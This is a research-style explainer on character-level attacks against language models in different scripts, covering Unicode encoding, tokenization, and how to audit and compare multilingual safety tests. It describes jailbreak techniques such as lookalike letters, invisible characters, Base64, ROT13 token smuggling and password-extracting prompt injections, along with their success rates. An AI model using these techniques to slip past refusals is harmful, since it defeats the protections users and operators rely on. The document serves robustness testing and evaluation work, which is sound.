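# Character-level attacks on language models across writing systems: what English-based tests miss and how to test more widely

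## Writing systems, encoded text and character-level attacks

A character-level attack is a small change to the characters of a text that makes a language model misread the text or ignore its own safety rules, while leaving the text fairly easy for a person to read. The attacker might drop a letter, swap in a lookalike from another alphabet, or add an invisible character. Researchers designed most tests for these attacks in English, which has 26 letters, hardly any accents, spaces between words, and one byte of storage per letter. Most languages lack at least one of these properties.

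A script, such as Latin, Arabic or Devanagari, is the set of signs people use to write a language. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, covered 172 scripts in its 2025 version, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Supported Scripts*. The next version, 18.0 (2026), has 172,808 characters, according to the Consortium's release announcement, and English prose uses well under a hundred of them.

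### Five kinds of writing system

Scripts differ in what a single sign stands for. Comrie, in *Writing Systems*, distinguishes five basic types on this ground.

In an alphabet, a letter stands for a consonant or a vowel, as in English *rat*. Letters and sounds often don't match one to one (the *sh* in *ship* is one sound), though in Finnish they nearly do.

Arabic and Hebrew are consonant scripts, in which writers normally leave out most of the vowels. The Hebrew letters for *p* and *h* together can be *po*, "here", or *pe*, "mouth", and readers can tell which only from context. Writers can add small marks to show the vowels, so the same word can be correctly spelled with or without them.

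In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and in Tamil, each consonant letter carries a vowel, usually *a*. A vowel sign attached to the letter replaces that vowel, so *ka* plus the sign for *i* gives *ki*. Another mark, the virama, removes the vowel, as the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard* (2014) explains. Thai works on a similar principle, and its vowel signs can stand above, below, before or after the consonant.

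In a syllable script, each sign stands for a whole syllable. Japanese hiragana, one of the two kana syllabaries, has ひ for *hi* and へ for *he*, and no part of either sign represents the *h* sound. Korean Hangul also writes each syllable as one square block, but the block contains separate letters for the opening consonant, the vowel and sometimes a closing consonant. Comrie counts Korean as alphabetic, while the Unicode Consortium puts Hangul in a class of its own among the syllabaries. Both classifications are reasonable, and an attacker can work at either level, by changing one letter inside a block or by replacing the whole block.

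Chinese characters stand for units of meaning. The characters 湖 ("lake") and 壶 ("pot") are both pronounced *hú*, so a syllable script would spell them the same way. Japanese mixes characters of this kind with kana in ordinary sentences.

These labels describe how a particular language uses a script, so the same script can have different labels in different languages. Arabic script is a consonant script when used for Arabic, but the versions used for Uyghur and Kurdish include all the vowels, which makes them alphabets by Comrie's definition. A test on Kurdish is therefore weak evidence about Arabic, even though the two share most of their letters.

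### One word on its way to a model

A computer stores the word *café* as a list of code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters. The first three letters have one code point each. As Phillips explained on a mailing list of W3C, which sets web standards, a computer can store the é as a single code point (U+00E9) or as a plain *e* followed by a combining accent (U+0065, U+0301). The word can therefore have four code points or five, and both versions look the same on the screen.

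W3C's *Character encodings* uses the term "user-perceived character" for what a reader sees as one character. In many scripts, it regularly consists of several code points. The Hindi word हूँ, for example, is a single user-perceived character made of three code points: a consonant, a vowel sign and a nasal mark. Most programs treat it inconsistently. Pressing backspace typically removes the marks one at a time and then the consonant, while deleting forwards usually removes the whole unit at once. "Delete one character" can therefore reasonably mean removing one code point or the whole unit, an ambiguity that doesn't arise in English.

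Next, the computer turns code points into bytes, usually with UTF-8, an encoding Ken Thompson devised in 1992. UTF-8 stores plain English text exactly as older systems did. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, sets out the ranges. Code points up to U+007F take one byte, those up to U+07FF take two, those up to U+FFFF take three, and the rest take four. The first byte indicates how many follow. A basic Latin letter therefore takes one byte, a Cyrillic, Hebrew or Arabic letter takes two, and a Devanagari letter, a Hangul block or a common Chinese character takes three. *Café* takes five bytes with the single-code é and six with the two-part one.

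The word for "water" shows how far these counts drift apart. The table uses the most compact standard encoding of each word.

| Language and script | Word | User-perceived characters | Code points | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Latin | water | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Swahili, Latin | maji | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Serbian, Latin | voda | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | вода | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Arabic, Arabic | ماء | 3 | 3 | 6 |
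| Hindi, Devanagari | पानी | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Japanese, hiragana | みず | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Korean, Hangul | 물 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese, Han | 水 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A word can take fewer bytes even in a script that uses more bytes per character. For example, "water" takes fewer bytes in Korean and Chinese than in English. But editing one character changes a fifth of the English word and all of the Chinese one.

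Many systems then normalize the text, which means rewriting it so that equivalent encodings become identical. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes the procedure. The program breaks every character into its smallest parts and sorts the combining marks into a fixed order. For the composed forms, it then recombines the parts wherever Unicode has a single code point for the combination. Both versions of *café* become the same string. The same steps give a Hangul block and the sequence of its separate letters the same encoding (물 takes one code point and three bytes as a block, but three code points and nine bytes as separate letters).

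Unicode's four normalization forms are not interchangeable. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text. NFKC also merges characters that differ in appearance, such as half-width and full-width katakana, and so turns 2⁵ into 25. That loss may be tolerable in a username but is clearly bad in a mathematics question.

Normalization has two gaps as a defense against attacks. First, joining two normalized strings can produce a string that is no longer normalized, because a mark at the start of the second may combine with the last letter of the first. Chat systems routinely join their own instructions to the user's text, so they would need to normalize after the join. The second gap is larger. When one script borrows a letter from another, the Unicode Consortium often encodes it again as a separate character, so Latin *a* and Cyrillic *а* remain different letters under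 all four normalization forms even though they look alike.

In the last step before text reaches the model, a tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens. Many current tokenizers use byte-level byte-pair encoding. During training, the algorithm starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, so frequent words become single tokens while rare material stays in pieces. Shravan (2026) explains in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* that a Devanagari letter's three bytes become three tokens if the training text held too little Devanagari for the algorithm to learn the merges. Two tokenizers with equally large vocabularies cut the same sentence in Odia, a language of eastern India, into 21 and 99 tokens.

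The two versions of *café* can also be tokenized differently. Without normalization, a tokenizer's vocabulary may contain two tokens that both look like é, as *TokSuite* (2025) points out. Some tokenizers also split text into word-like chunks before they look for merges, and *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) identifies splitting patterns that match letters but overlook combining marks. These patterns split a two-part é into an *e* and a separate accent before any merges. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares composed and decomposed text in Ethiopic and Arabic script, on the suspicion that a mismatch could double the token count where marks are frequent.

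The model receives only the sequence of token numbers. If two texts look identical to a person but tokenize differently, the model must learn from its training data that they mean the same thing.

### The basic edits

A character-level attack can insert, delete or replace a character, or swap two adjacent ones. The usual measure of these edits is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with *Hello*. *Helo*, *Hallo* and *Helloo* are each one edit away, and *Haloo* is two. A swap such as *Hlelo* also counts as two edits, although it is a single typing mistake.

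Two further edits have their own names because of how they look to the reader. A lookalike edit replaces a character with a homoglyph, which has a different code point but the same or nearly the same shape. An invisible edit inserts a code point that displays nothing. In Levenshtein distance, the first is an ordinary replacement and the second an ordinary insertion, and each counts as one edit.

These characters do affect software. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) tested a short sentence containing emojis and a word spelled with lookalike letters. A human reader would count eight words, but one standard text-analysis program counted nine and two others counted thirteen. Unicode 18.0 recommends making some misused invisible characters visible, because researchers have shown that strings of them can be used to attack AI applications. But removing every invisible character would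 lose useful information. *Institutional Books* (2026) notes that the zero-width space marks possible word and line breaks in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese text, although its own pipeline for cleaning scanned books strips the character out.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a model *k*-robust on a sentence if no version of the sentence within *k* edits changes the model's output. Testing every version is impractical for all but very small cases. For a text of *n* characters in a script with *g* signs, their upper limit on the number of texts within one edit is (*g* + 1)(2*n* + 1), because the edit can be made at any character or gap, and each of those places can take any sign or none. Five letters of a 26-letter alphabet give at most 297 candidates, while five Hangul blocks, drawn from 11,172 possible blocks, give up to 122,903. A one-edit limit can therefore leave an attacker with many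 more texts to choose from in Hangul, but most of them would be nonsense to a Korean reader, so the larger number doesn't show that Korean is easier to attack.

Their own attack, Charmer, avoids the full search by estimating which positions in the text most affect the model's output and trying replacements only there. It keeps the most damaging replacement and repeats. When BERT, an older language model, sorted English news items by topic, Charmer succeeded on 98.51% of inputs with fewer than four edits on average. Spelling-correction defences helped only under strict limits on the attacker. Lifting just one of these limits could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

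### Two outcomes under one name

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which an attack reaches its goal, so the number is meaningless until the goal is clear. In the Charmer experiments, an attack succeeds when the model gives a wrong label, whereas in safety reports it succeeds when the model complies with a request it should have refused.

For an ordinary task, a sensible definition starts from the items that the model gets right in clean form:

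*task success rate = items right before the edit and wrong after it ÷ items right before the edit*

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the edits turn 20 of those 80 answers wrong, the rate is 25%.

For refusals, the matching definition starts from the requests that the model turns down in clean form:

*refusal success rate = requests refused before the edit and fulfilled after it ÷ requests refused before the edit*

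Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and fulfils the other 10. After the edits, it fulfils 25, including the original 10. The attack converted 15 of 90 refusals, about 17%. Reporting 25 out of 100 as the attack's success rate would wrongly include the 10 requests the model already fulfilled. A request should count as fulfilled only if the answer contains what was requested, so gibberish doesn't count even if the model stops refusing.

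The main reason to keep the two rates separate is that they can move in opposite directions. Heavy edits that make a question unintelligible to the model will raise the task rate. The same edits to a harmful request may well lower the refusal rate, because the model can't carry out an instruction it can't understand. To get past a refusal, an edit has to disrupt whatever triggers the refusal while keeping the meaning clear to the model. A script in which models badly misread edited text could therefore look fragile on the task rate and safe on the refusal rate.

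### Language, script and resource level

If a tester makes comparable edits to English and Hindi prompts and finds more damage in Hindi, the cause could be the Devanagari script. It could also be differences in grammar, vocabulary or resource level, meaning how much text and tooling exists for each language.

One script can serve hundreds of languages, as Latin does, and one language can use several scripts. Serbian is commonly written in both Cyrillic and Latin, so a tester can change the script without changing the language, for example by writing *вода* as *voda*. The comparison is good but not perfect, since a model may have been trained on far more Serbian in one script than in the other.

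Swahili separates the factors in another way. Its usual script is Latin, the same as for English, but there is much less Swahili text to train on. If attacks work better in Swahili than in English, non-Latin letters cannot be the cause. (Swahili also appears occasionally in Arabic script, which would allow a comparison like the Serbian one, with even scarcer text.)

The script itself could plausibly make an attack more effective, since it may have more lookalikes, break into more tokens, or pack more meaning into each sign. To show that it does, a tester would need to find a difference that remains when the language, the amount of training text and the size of the edit are as nearly equal as possible.

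## What English-based test sets leave out

Few test sets contain comparable items in several scripts, because most safety research on language models deals with English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published at the main language technology conferences from 2020 to 2024. The gap between the number of English-only papers and the number on other languages grew from 5 a year to 83 over that period. Chinese received about a tenth of the attention that English did. Just over half of the English-only papers (50.6%) did not name the language they studied.

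The count probably misses some work on character-level attacks. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues point out in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (2026) that Yong and colleagues selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and the abstract of a paper on misspelled input may use only the term "robustness". Still, safety datasets show the same imbalance. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a catalogue by Röttger and colleagues in which 78.5% are exclusively in English.

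One review covers 43 studies that go beyond English. Their datasets include 111 languages, but Indo-European languages appear in 84.6% of the datasets and Dravidian languages, such as Tamil and Telugu, in fewer than 11%. The ten most frequent languages use only six scripts, and five of the ten use Latin script. Only 30% of the datasets explicitly include adversarial examples, a label that also covers role-play and language mixing.

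The review gives little information about scripts. The reviewers' form for recording each study has fields for languages, dataset size and attack style, but none for script, so a reader can look up how many datasets include Hindi but not how many of them change a Devanagari letter. The reviewers also count Simplified and Traditional Chinese as one language, because some papers don't specify which they used.

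### Auditing a test set

An auditor can recover this information by labeling every item with the language and script of its content, the script used in the edit, and whether the item is an original or a translation.

A program can fill in the two script labels. Unicode assigns most visible characters to a script, so the program can compare the clean and edited texts to find the script of any characters the edit added. If the edit only deletes or swaps characters, the label is the script of those characters. Invisible characters need their own label because most belong to no particular script. The people who made the set have to supply the origin.

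Suppose a company tests a library's chatbot with nine invented questions about opening hours.

| Item | Language | Content script | Edit | Edit's script | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Latin | Two letters swapped | Latin | Native |
| 2 | English | Latin | One Cyrillic lookalike | Cyrillic | Native |
| 3 | English | Latin | One Greek lookalike | Greek | Native |
| 4 | English | Latin | One invisible character | None | Native |
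| 5 | Swahili | Latin | One letter deleted | Latin | Translated |
| 6 | Hindi | Devanagari | Enciphered English question | Latin | Translated |
| 7 | Hindi | Devanagari | Cyrillic lookalike in an English name | Cyrillic | Translated |
| 8 | Arabic | Arabic | Enciphered English question | Latin | Translated |
| 9 | Arabic | Arabic | Swapped letters, which the translator corrected | No edit left | Translated |

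The company could truthfully advertise four languages and five scripts. Sorting the items by script and origin makes the set look much smaller.

| Content script and origin | Edit within the same script | Edit from another script | Invisible character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin, native | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Latin, translated | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Devanagari, native | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devanagari, translated | 0 | 2 | 0 |
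| Arabic, native | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic, translated | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Twelve of the eighteen cells are empty. No item changes a Devanagari or Arabic letter, and nobody wrote an item in Hindi or Arabic. Cyrillic and Greek have no row because they appear only as sources of lookalikes.

The translator conscientiously corrected the swapped letters in item 9, which left an ordinary question. If the company doesn't notice, it will count the model's correct answer as a resisted attack.

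A chatbot that serves only English and Swahili speakers may not need Arabic items, so an empty cell isn't necessarily a fault. But the company can't make claims about a cell it never tested, and one or two items are too few to give a meaningful percentage.

### Other scripts as a source of lookalikes

An English test set can look multilingual because its edits use characters from many scripts. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. The study applied fifteen kinds of edit to ten base prompts, on subjects such as hate speech and private information, in more than 2,800 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the model broke its content policy or followed the attacker's instructions despite its safety rules.

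Replacing letters with lookalikes from other scripts succeeded in 58.7% of attempts, inserting zero-width spaces or joiners in 54.2%, and reordering characters in 64.9%. Success rates varied far more between models than between types of edit, averaging 85.5% on Mistral 7B and 18.5% on gpt-oss-20b.

The characters from other scripts in this study all stand in for Latin letters, so the 58.7% measures how models handle disguised English. It doesn't measure how they handle Russian prompts, even if many of the substitutes were Cyrillic. The most successful edits were the standard data encodings Base64 and hexadecimal, which succeeded in 64.3% and 67.1% of attempts, and both also turn a text into a string made up almost entirely of Latin letters and digits. Sarabamoun acknowledges that the test material is "primarily English-centric" and may miss attacks that work better in other writing systems.

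The percentages are also unreliable as measurements of English. Sarabamoun gives no success rate for the unedited prompts, so some of the successes may be requests that the models would have fulfilled without the edits. Much of the scoring used keyword matching, and people checked the ambiguous cases.

A set like this also can't show whether a defence damages ordinary text in other scripts. Sarabamoun recommends removing or replacing zero-width characters before tokenization. That would look harmless in an English test but would cause damage in scripts that need these characters, such as Thai and Khmer.

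### The ten-language exercise

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that translating English items is still the main way to build safety datasets for these languages, although it repeatedly distorts meaning. For a character-level item, the translator must also decide whether to leave the edit in English, invent a counterpart or silently correct it, and each choice produces a different test.

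An exercise by government AI safety institutes shows this in practice. Institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part in the period up to February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) summarised the exercise that month, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gave the full account the following January.

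Singapore led the work and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts in five harm categories: 148 on privacy, 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and 251 on jailbreaking. Translators turned these into over 6,000 prompts in the other languages, partly by correcting machine translations. The sets for some languages include only some of the English prompts.

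The jailbreaking prompts are prompt injections, texts meant to make a model override earlier instructions, for example by revealing a password it should keep secret. One of the sixteen kinds, "token smuggling", disguises words so that the model doesn't detect a forbidden request. An injection counted as successful if the answer met a stated condition, such as containing the password.

Reviewers who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% were acceptable on one model and 73.7% on the other, and every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Protection against intellectual property violations was strongest in most languages. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, especially outside English, with only about 50% of answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and even Latin-script Swahili on at least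 one model.

English didn't always score highest. On privacy, it trailed the top-scoring language by about 8 points on one model and about 14 on the other.

Japan's institute also ran the tests itself, in a slightly different computing environment. On one model, prompt injection succeeded on 160 of 251 Japanese prompts (63.7%) and 66 of 251 English ones (26.3%). On the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. The gap on the first model is large, but its exact size is uncertain because only 36.3% of the Japanese answers were acceptable in this run, whereas the joint results put the weaker Japanese score at about 50%.

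The gap also didn't appear for every kind of risk. In a sample of about 50, the first model gave acceptable answers to 91.7% of Japanese prompts about private and sensitive information and 89.6% of English ones.

South Korea's reviewers found a difference in the same direction. In the 127 cases they examined where the models' answers really differed between Korean and English, the injection worked only in Korean 98 times and only in English 29 times.

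These results are good evidence that prompt injection worked better in Japanese and Korean on these two models, but only weak evidence about character-level attacks. Many of the injections use ordinary language, for example by telling the model to forget its instructions, and neither country breaks its totals down by kind of attack.

### What happened to the disguised text

The translators had instructions to leave "gibberish" (such as ciphers), computer code, file paths and proper names unchanged.

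One French prompt tells the model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asks it to decode a sentence in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the 26-letter alphabet. The encoded sentence is an English question about the first crewed mission to land on the moon, so the item tests whether a model can decode English while following French instructions. The two script labels wouldn't show this, because French and English both use the Latin script. An auditor should therefore also note the language of the edited words whenever it differs from that of the rest of the prompt.

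The rule made some sense, because ROT13 has no standard equivalent for Korean or Japanese and the models would be unlikely to know a newly invented cipher. For French, however, the team could have translated the question first and then enciphered the translation.

Translation also introduced unplanned edits. One Malay prompt was meant to ask for the English word *Hello* in Spanish, but the translation dropped an "l" and made it *Helo*. The model refused because *Helo* isn't an English word. In another Malay prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent.

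The Telugu translators worked from an English translation of Japanese originals, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu. One model misread the name Atsushi Kuwata and his school, Bunkyo High School, as "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School", then refused to discuss him on privacy grounds. The refusal looks like a good result unless someone checks how the model read the name.

The attacks also covered fewer scripts than the list of ten languages suggests. Canada's team translated 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, none of them prompt injections, and reported none in the Telugu test either. The exercise therefore included Farsi in Arabic script, but no Farsi prompt contained disguised text. Devanagari appears in the injection set, but in a Japanese banking prompt that ends with a question in Hindi.

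### French results by type of attack

The French results suggest that not every attack works better outside English. Both models responded acceptably to more than 90% of the token-smuggling attempts, which disguise text, but the figure dropped to 20% for attacks that manipulate the output format.

Across all prompt injections, the models did 8 to 10 points better in English than in French, but on private information they did 6 to 8 points better in French. The average gap across all tasks was only about 1 point, so reporting that figure alone would hide most of these differences.

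The Mandarin results offer some support. Australia's reviewers list three kinds of injection that the models resisted less than half the time, and disguised text isn't one of them. The three are giving many examples, repeating tokens, and manipulating the output format.

The 90% figure is still less reassuring than it sounds. In the moon example, the model wrongly decoded the sentence as a question about the world's largest country. The answer counted as acceptable because the model never discussed space travel. A better model might decode the question correctly, answer it and score worse.

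The sample is small as well. The 251 prompts cover sixteen kinds of attack, an average of about sixteen each, so one answer can change the percentage for that kind by about six points. Because the cipher stayed in English, the result doesn't show how the models would handle disguised French. The French study also gives no English scores by type of attack, so readers can't tell whether token smuggling worked better or worse in French than in English.

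### How reliable the labels are

A third language model, the judge, labelled the answers before human reviewers checked them. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages until people examined them, with especially noticeable errors in Telugu and Farsi. Vij and colleagues give the disagreement rate for the six languages where it exceeded 5%.

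| Language | Script | Prompt-injection items | Judge-human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Kana and Han | Yes | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Telugu | None reported | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Han | Yes | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Arabic | No | 8.9% |
| French | Latin | Yes | 8.3% |
| Korean | Hangul | Yes | 6.7% |

These rates aren't fully comparable. Prompt injection produced the most disagreements in every non-English language where a team tested it. The Telugu test apparently included no prompt-injection items, so its 15.0% rate might have been higher on the full set.

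The 8.3% figure for French in the joint results may measure disagreement about whether answers were refusals, rather than whether they were acceptable. France's team reports 8% disagreement on refusals in the sets without prompt injection, and 97% agreement on acceptability.

The Japanese team shows which way the errors ran. On 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from one model, and the judge caught 41. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. Relying on the judge alone would have cut the first model's failure rate from about 20% to 10%. (A tester can correct for such errors by having people label a sample in each language.)

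Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful details followed. The reviewers could see the judge's verdict while making their own, which may have made them agree with it more often.

Disguised text adds another source of error, because scoring can depend on exact spelling. In one Korean case, the scoring didn't treat "4ever" as equivalent to the password "F0r3v3r". The judge also missed a French answer in which the model refused to reveal a password but said it was not "Delta012", which was the actual password.

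The whole exercise has other limits. Each language had one run, although earlier repeat runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin gave consistent totals. Farsi and Telugu each had one reviewer, while Korean had four, who sometimes disagreed with one another and occasionally changed their own minds.

The testers also put the protective instructions and the attack into one message, which makes it less clear which instructions the model should obey. Many real systems keep them separate. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for models in use at the end of 2026. The problems with the translated items don't depend on the model, so they would distort a test of a newer one just as much.

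### Edits with no English original

Some character-level edits have no English equivalent, such as adding or removing optional vowel marks in Arabic or changing one letter inside a Korean syllable block. Even a careful translation of an English test set will leave these edits out, because no English item would prompt a translator to make them.

People who start from material in the language are more likely to find such edits. ChineseSafe, a benchmark built from Chinese web text, has a category for "variant/homophonic words", a kind of evasion that a test set translated from English would miss. Krasnodębska and colleagues later merged the categories of all the studies in their review and placed this one under toxicity and discrimination. That is reasonable for a list of harms, but it hides that the category concerns how people write a word.

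Newer test sets contain more native writing. Lemofouet and colleagues list LinguaSafe, which combines translated, adapted and natively written prompts in twelve languages, and SEA-SafeguardBench, which uses native-language prompts about risks in Southeast Asia. Native prompts avoid foreign names and irrelevant laws, but a tester could still attack a well-written Thai prompt with character edits designed for English.

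The audit has the same weakness, because its columns cover only the kinds of edit the auditor already knows. An edit the auditor hasn't thought of has no column, so it won't show up as an empty cell. Before drawing the table, the auditor should ask regular readers and writers of each script how people misspell, abbreviate and disguise words in it.

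## How to compare attacks across scripts fairly

Suppose a tester finds that swapped letters fool a model on 20% of English questions and 30% of Hebrew ones. The gap might come from the Hebrew script, but it might also have other causes. The swaps may have done more damage to the Hebrew text, the model may already have been struggling with clean Hebrew, there may have been too few questions, or whoever labelled the Hebrew answers may have made more mistakes. The tester has to deal with each of these before attributing the gap to the script.

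### Units for the edit budget

An edit budget is the amount of change an attack may make, and its unit matters as much as its size. For example, the Chinese sentence "图书馆明天下午四点开门,请记得带借书证。" has 20 characters, including punctuation. Its English translation has 100, including punctuation and spaces: "The library opens at four o'clock tomorrow afternoon, so please remember to bring your library card." A budget of 10% of characters therefore allows two edits in Chinese and ten in English.

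Ten edits could damage ten of the sixteen English words, but most of those words would lose one letter and stay recognizable. Two edits can damage at most two of the nine Chinese words, but replacing one character often removes half a word, because two-character words make up more than 70% of the modern Chinese vocabulary (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition*). If an edit replaces 四 ("four"), the opening time is lost, whereas an English reader can still work it out from "foor o'clock".

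It's hard to say which of these attacks alters the text more, because the answer depends on the unit of measurement. The English attack changes a much larger share of the words, but the Chinese attack destroys more of each word it changes.

| Budget | Chinese sentence | English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of code points | 2 of 20 | 10 of 100 |
| 10% of user-perceived characters | 2 of 20 | 10 of 100 |
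| 10% of UTF-8 bytes | 6 of 60 | 10 of 100 |
| 10% of words | 1 of 9 | 1 or 2 of 16 |
| Two edits at any length | 10% of characters | 2% of characters |

Code points are the easiest unit to count, but in Hindi they split what a reader sees as one letter. User-perceived characters avoid that problem, though one may be a single letter in English and a whole word in Chinese. Bytes are a poor unit because a one-byte budget can't replace a Chinese character. Counting words measures how much of the text an attack touches but not how badly it damages each word, and in Chinese or Thai a program first has to guess where the words begin and end.

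Dividing by length doesn't solve the problem either. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides the edit distance between two texts by the length of the longer one. This works there because the transcript and the reference are in the same script. For the library sentence, the same measure gives both attacks a score of 0.1.

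### Matching on legibility

A character-level attack is supposed to leave the text readable, so readability is a better basis for comparison than the number of edits. The tester can choose how many edits to make in each script so that the edited texts are equally readable to people who know the languages.

The effect of the same kind of character edit can differ a lot between scripts. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, Velan and Frost (2007) showed Hebrew-English bilinguals sentences in both languages, rapidly and one word at a time, and asked them to reproduce what they had read. Some words had swapped letters. The swaps made little difference in English, but the same readers did much worse on the swapped words in Hebrew.

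Most Hebrew and Arabic words contain a root, usually of three consonants, which carries the core meaning. Swapping two of these consonants often produces another real root. For example, the Arabic بدل ("switched") becomes بلد ("dulled"). *Parafoveal processing of orthographic, morphological, and semantic information during reading Arabic* (Hermena, Juma and AlJassmi, 2021) cites estimates that a swap makes another real root about 54% of the time in Arabic, whereas a swap in English makes another word only about 7% of the time. In the paper's eye-tracking experiment with 77 Arabic readers, a glimpse of a word with swapped root letters disrupted the reading of the correct word that replaced it, especially if the swap had made a real root.

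Neither the alphabet nor the language family is a sufficient explanation alone. Maltese is also Semitic, but its spelling includes the vowels, and Maltese readers cope with swapped root letters about as well as English readers do.

Chinese readers can recognize a two-character word even when its characters are reversed. Song and colleagues asked 56 second-graders to decide whether pairs of characters were real words. Reversed words, such as 瓜西 for 西瓜 ("watermelon"), were harder to reject than pairs of unrelated characters, which suggests that the children still saw the original word. Levenshtein distance counts reversing two characters and replacing both as two edits each, even though reversal leaves the reader much more information about the original word.

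Even within English, the number of edits is a poor guide to legibility. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, collected 30,320 judgements of English words with some letters replaced by lookalikes. When they predicted legibility from the number of letters replaced and the distance from the original, the predictions agreed with the researchers' own judgements only 56.7% of the time.

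Testers shouldn't assume that an attack leaves text readable. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) covers attacks that change whole words. People rated the clarity of the attacked texts at 2.60 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

To make attacks equally legible across scripts, the tester applies each attack to the same sentences at several strengths, perhaps editing one word in twenty, ten, five and three. Native readers who haven't seen the originals type out what they think each sentence says. For each script, the tester finds the strength at which readers recover the same share of the edited words, say 90%, and uses that strength against the model.

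Seth and colleagues paid readers about $0.12 for a batch of 20 comparisons, so their labels would have cost under $200 before fees and discarded work. But English readers are easy to find online, and the team still turned away 686 people who failed the first quality check. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, is a better guide to costs in other languages. Its native speakers were paid $0.20 to label one model answer. At that rate, 50 sentences at four strengths with three readers each would cost $120 for one kind of edit in one script. Ten scripts and five kinds of edit would cost $6,000, and probably more, since typing a sentence takes longer than choosing a label.

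Matching attacks by legibility shows how much an attacker can achieve while the text stays readable, but not how much damage a single edit does, so the tester should also report the number of edits. In very short prompts, even the smallest possible edit may make the text too hard to read. Legibility puts no limit on invisible characters, because people can read the text however many it contains. For those, the share of words altered is a reasonable substitute.

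### One language in two scripts

Equally readable attacks can still have different effects because the languages differ. Comparing two scripts of the same language, such as Latin and Cyrillic for Serbian, avoids this problem, and a program can convert Serbian text from one script to the other almost letter for letter.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) tests whether Google's Gemma models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, represent a Serbian sentence the same way in Latin and Cyrillic script. Karne wrote 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and recorded which internal features each sentence activated. The overlap between two sentences ranges from 0, when they share no features, to 1, when they share all of them. The same sentence in the two scripts averaged 0.58, compared with about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase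 in the same script and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts.

So the models seem to treat the two versions largely as the same sentence, although the tokenizer gives them no tokens in common. That makes Serbian a useful control, but the two versions aren't fully equivalent. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether automatic descriptions of a model's features still hold when the wording, language or script changes. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the miss rate at an early layer was 22.6% for Latin Serbian and 23.8% for Cyrillic, a difference that could easily be noise. The gap was clear at a late layer, where the rate was 27.9% for Latin and 37.3% for Cyrillic. A tester therefore needs a clean score for each script before attacking either.

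Converting text to another script after editing it can also change the attack. The Cyrillic letter њ corresponds to two Latin letters, *nj*, so the Serbian word for "book" has five letters in Cyrillic (*књига*) and six in Latin (*knjiga*). If the tester swaps the *n* and *j* and then converts the word to Cyrillic, the result is *кјнига*, which has one more letter than *књига* and so isn't a swap in Cyrillic. It's safer to convert the clean text first and then edit each version separately.

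The remaining problem is that the scripts may differ in how much training text they have. Karne says that Serbian speakers use Latin and Cyrillic about equally in everyday life, but Shim and colleagues, in their work on speech recognition, treat Cyrillic as the less frequent and lower-resource script.

Turkic languages can help separate the effect of the script from that of the training text. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same school exam questions in two scripts. The table shows the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the number of words in FineWeb 2, a large collection of web text.

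| Language | Cyrillic score | Latin score | Arabic-script score | Words in FineWeb 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean Tatar | 66.1% | 80.0% | – | 1.9 million Cyrillic, 21.4 million Latin |
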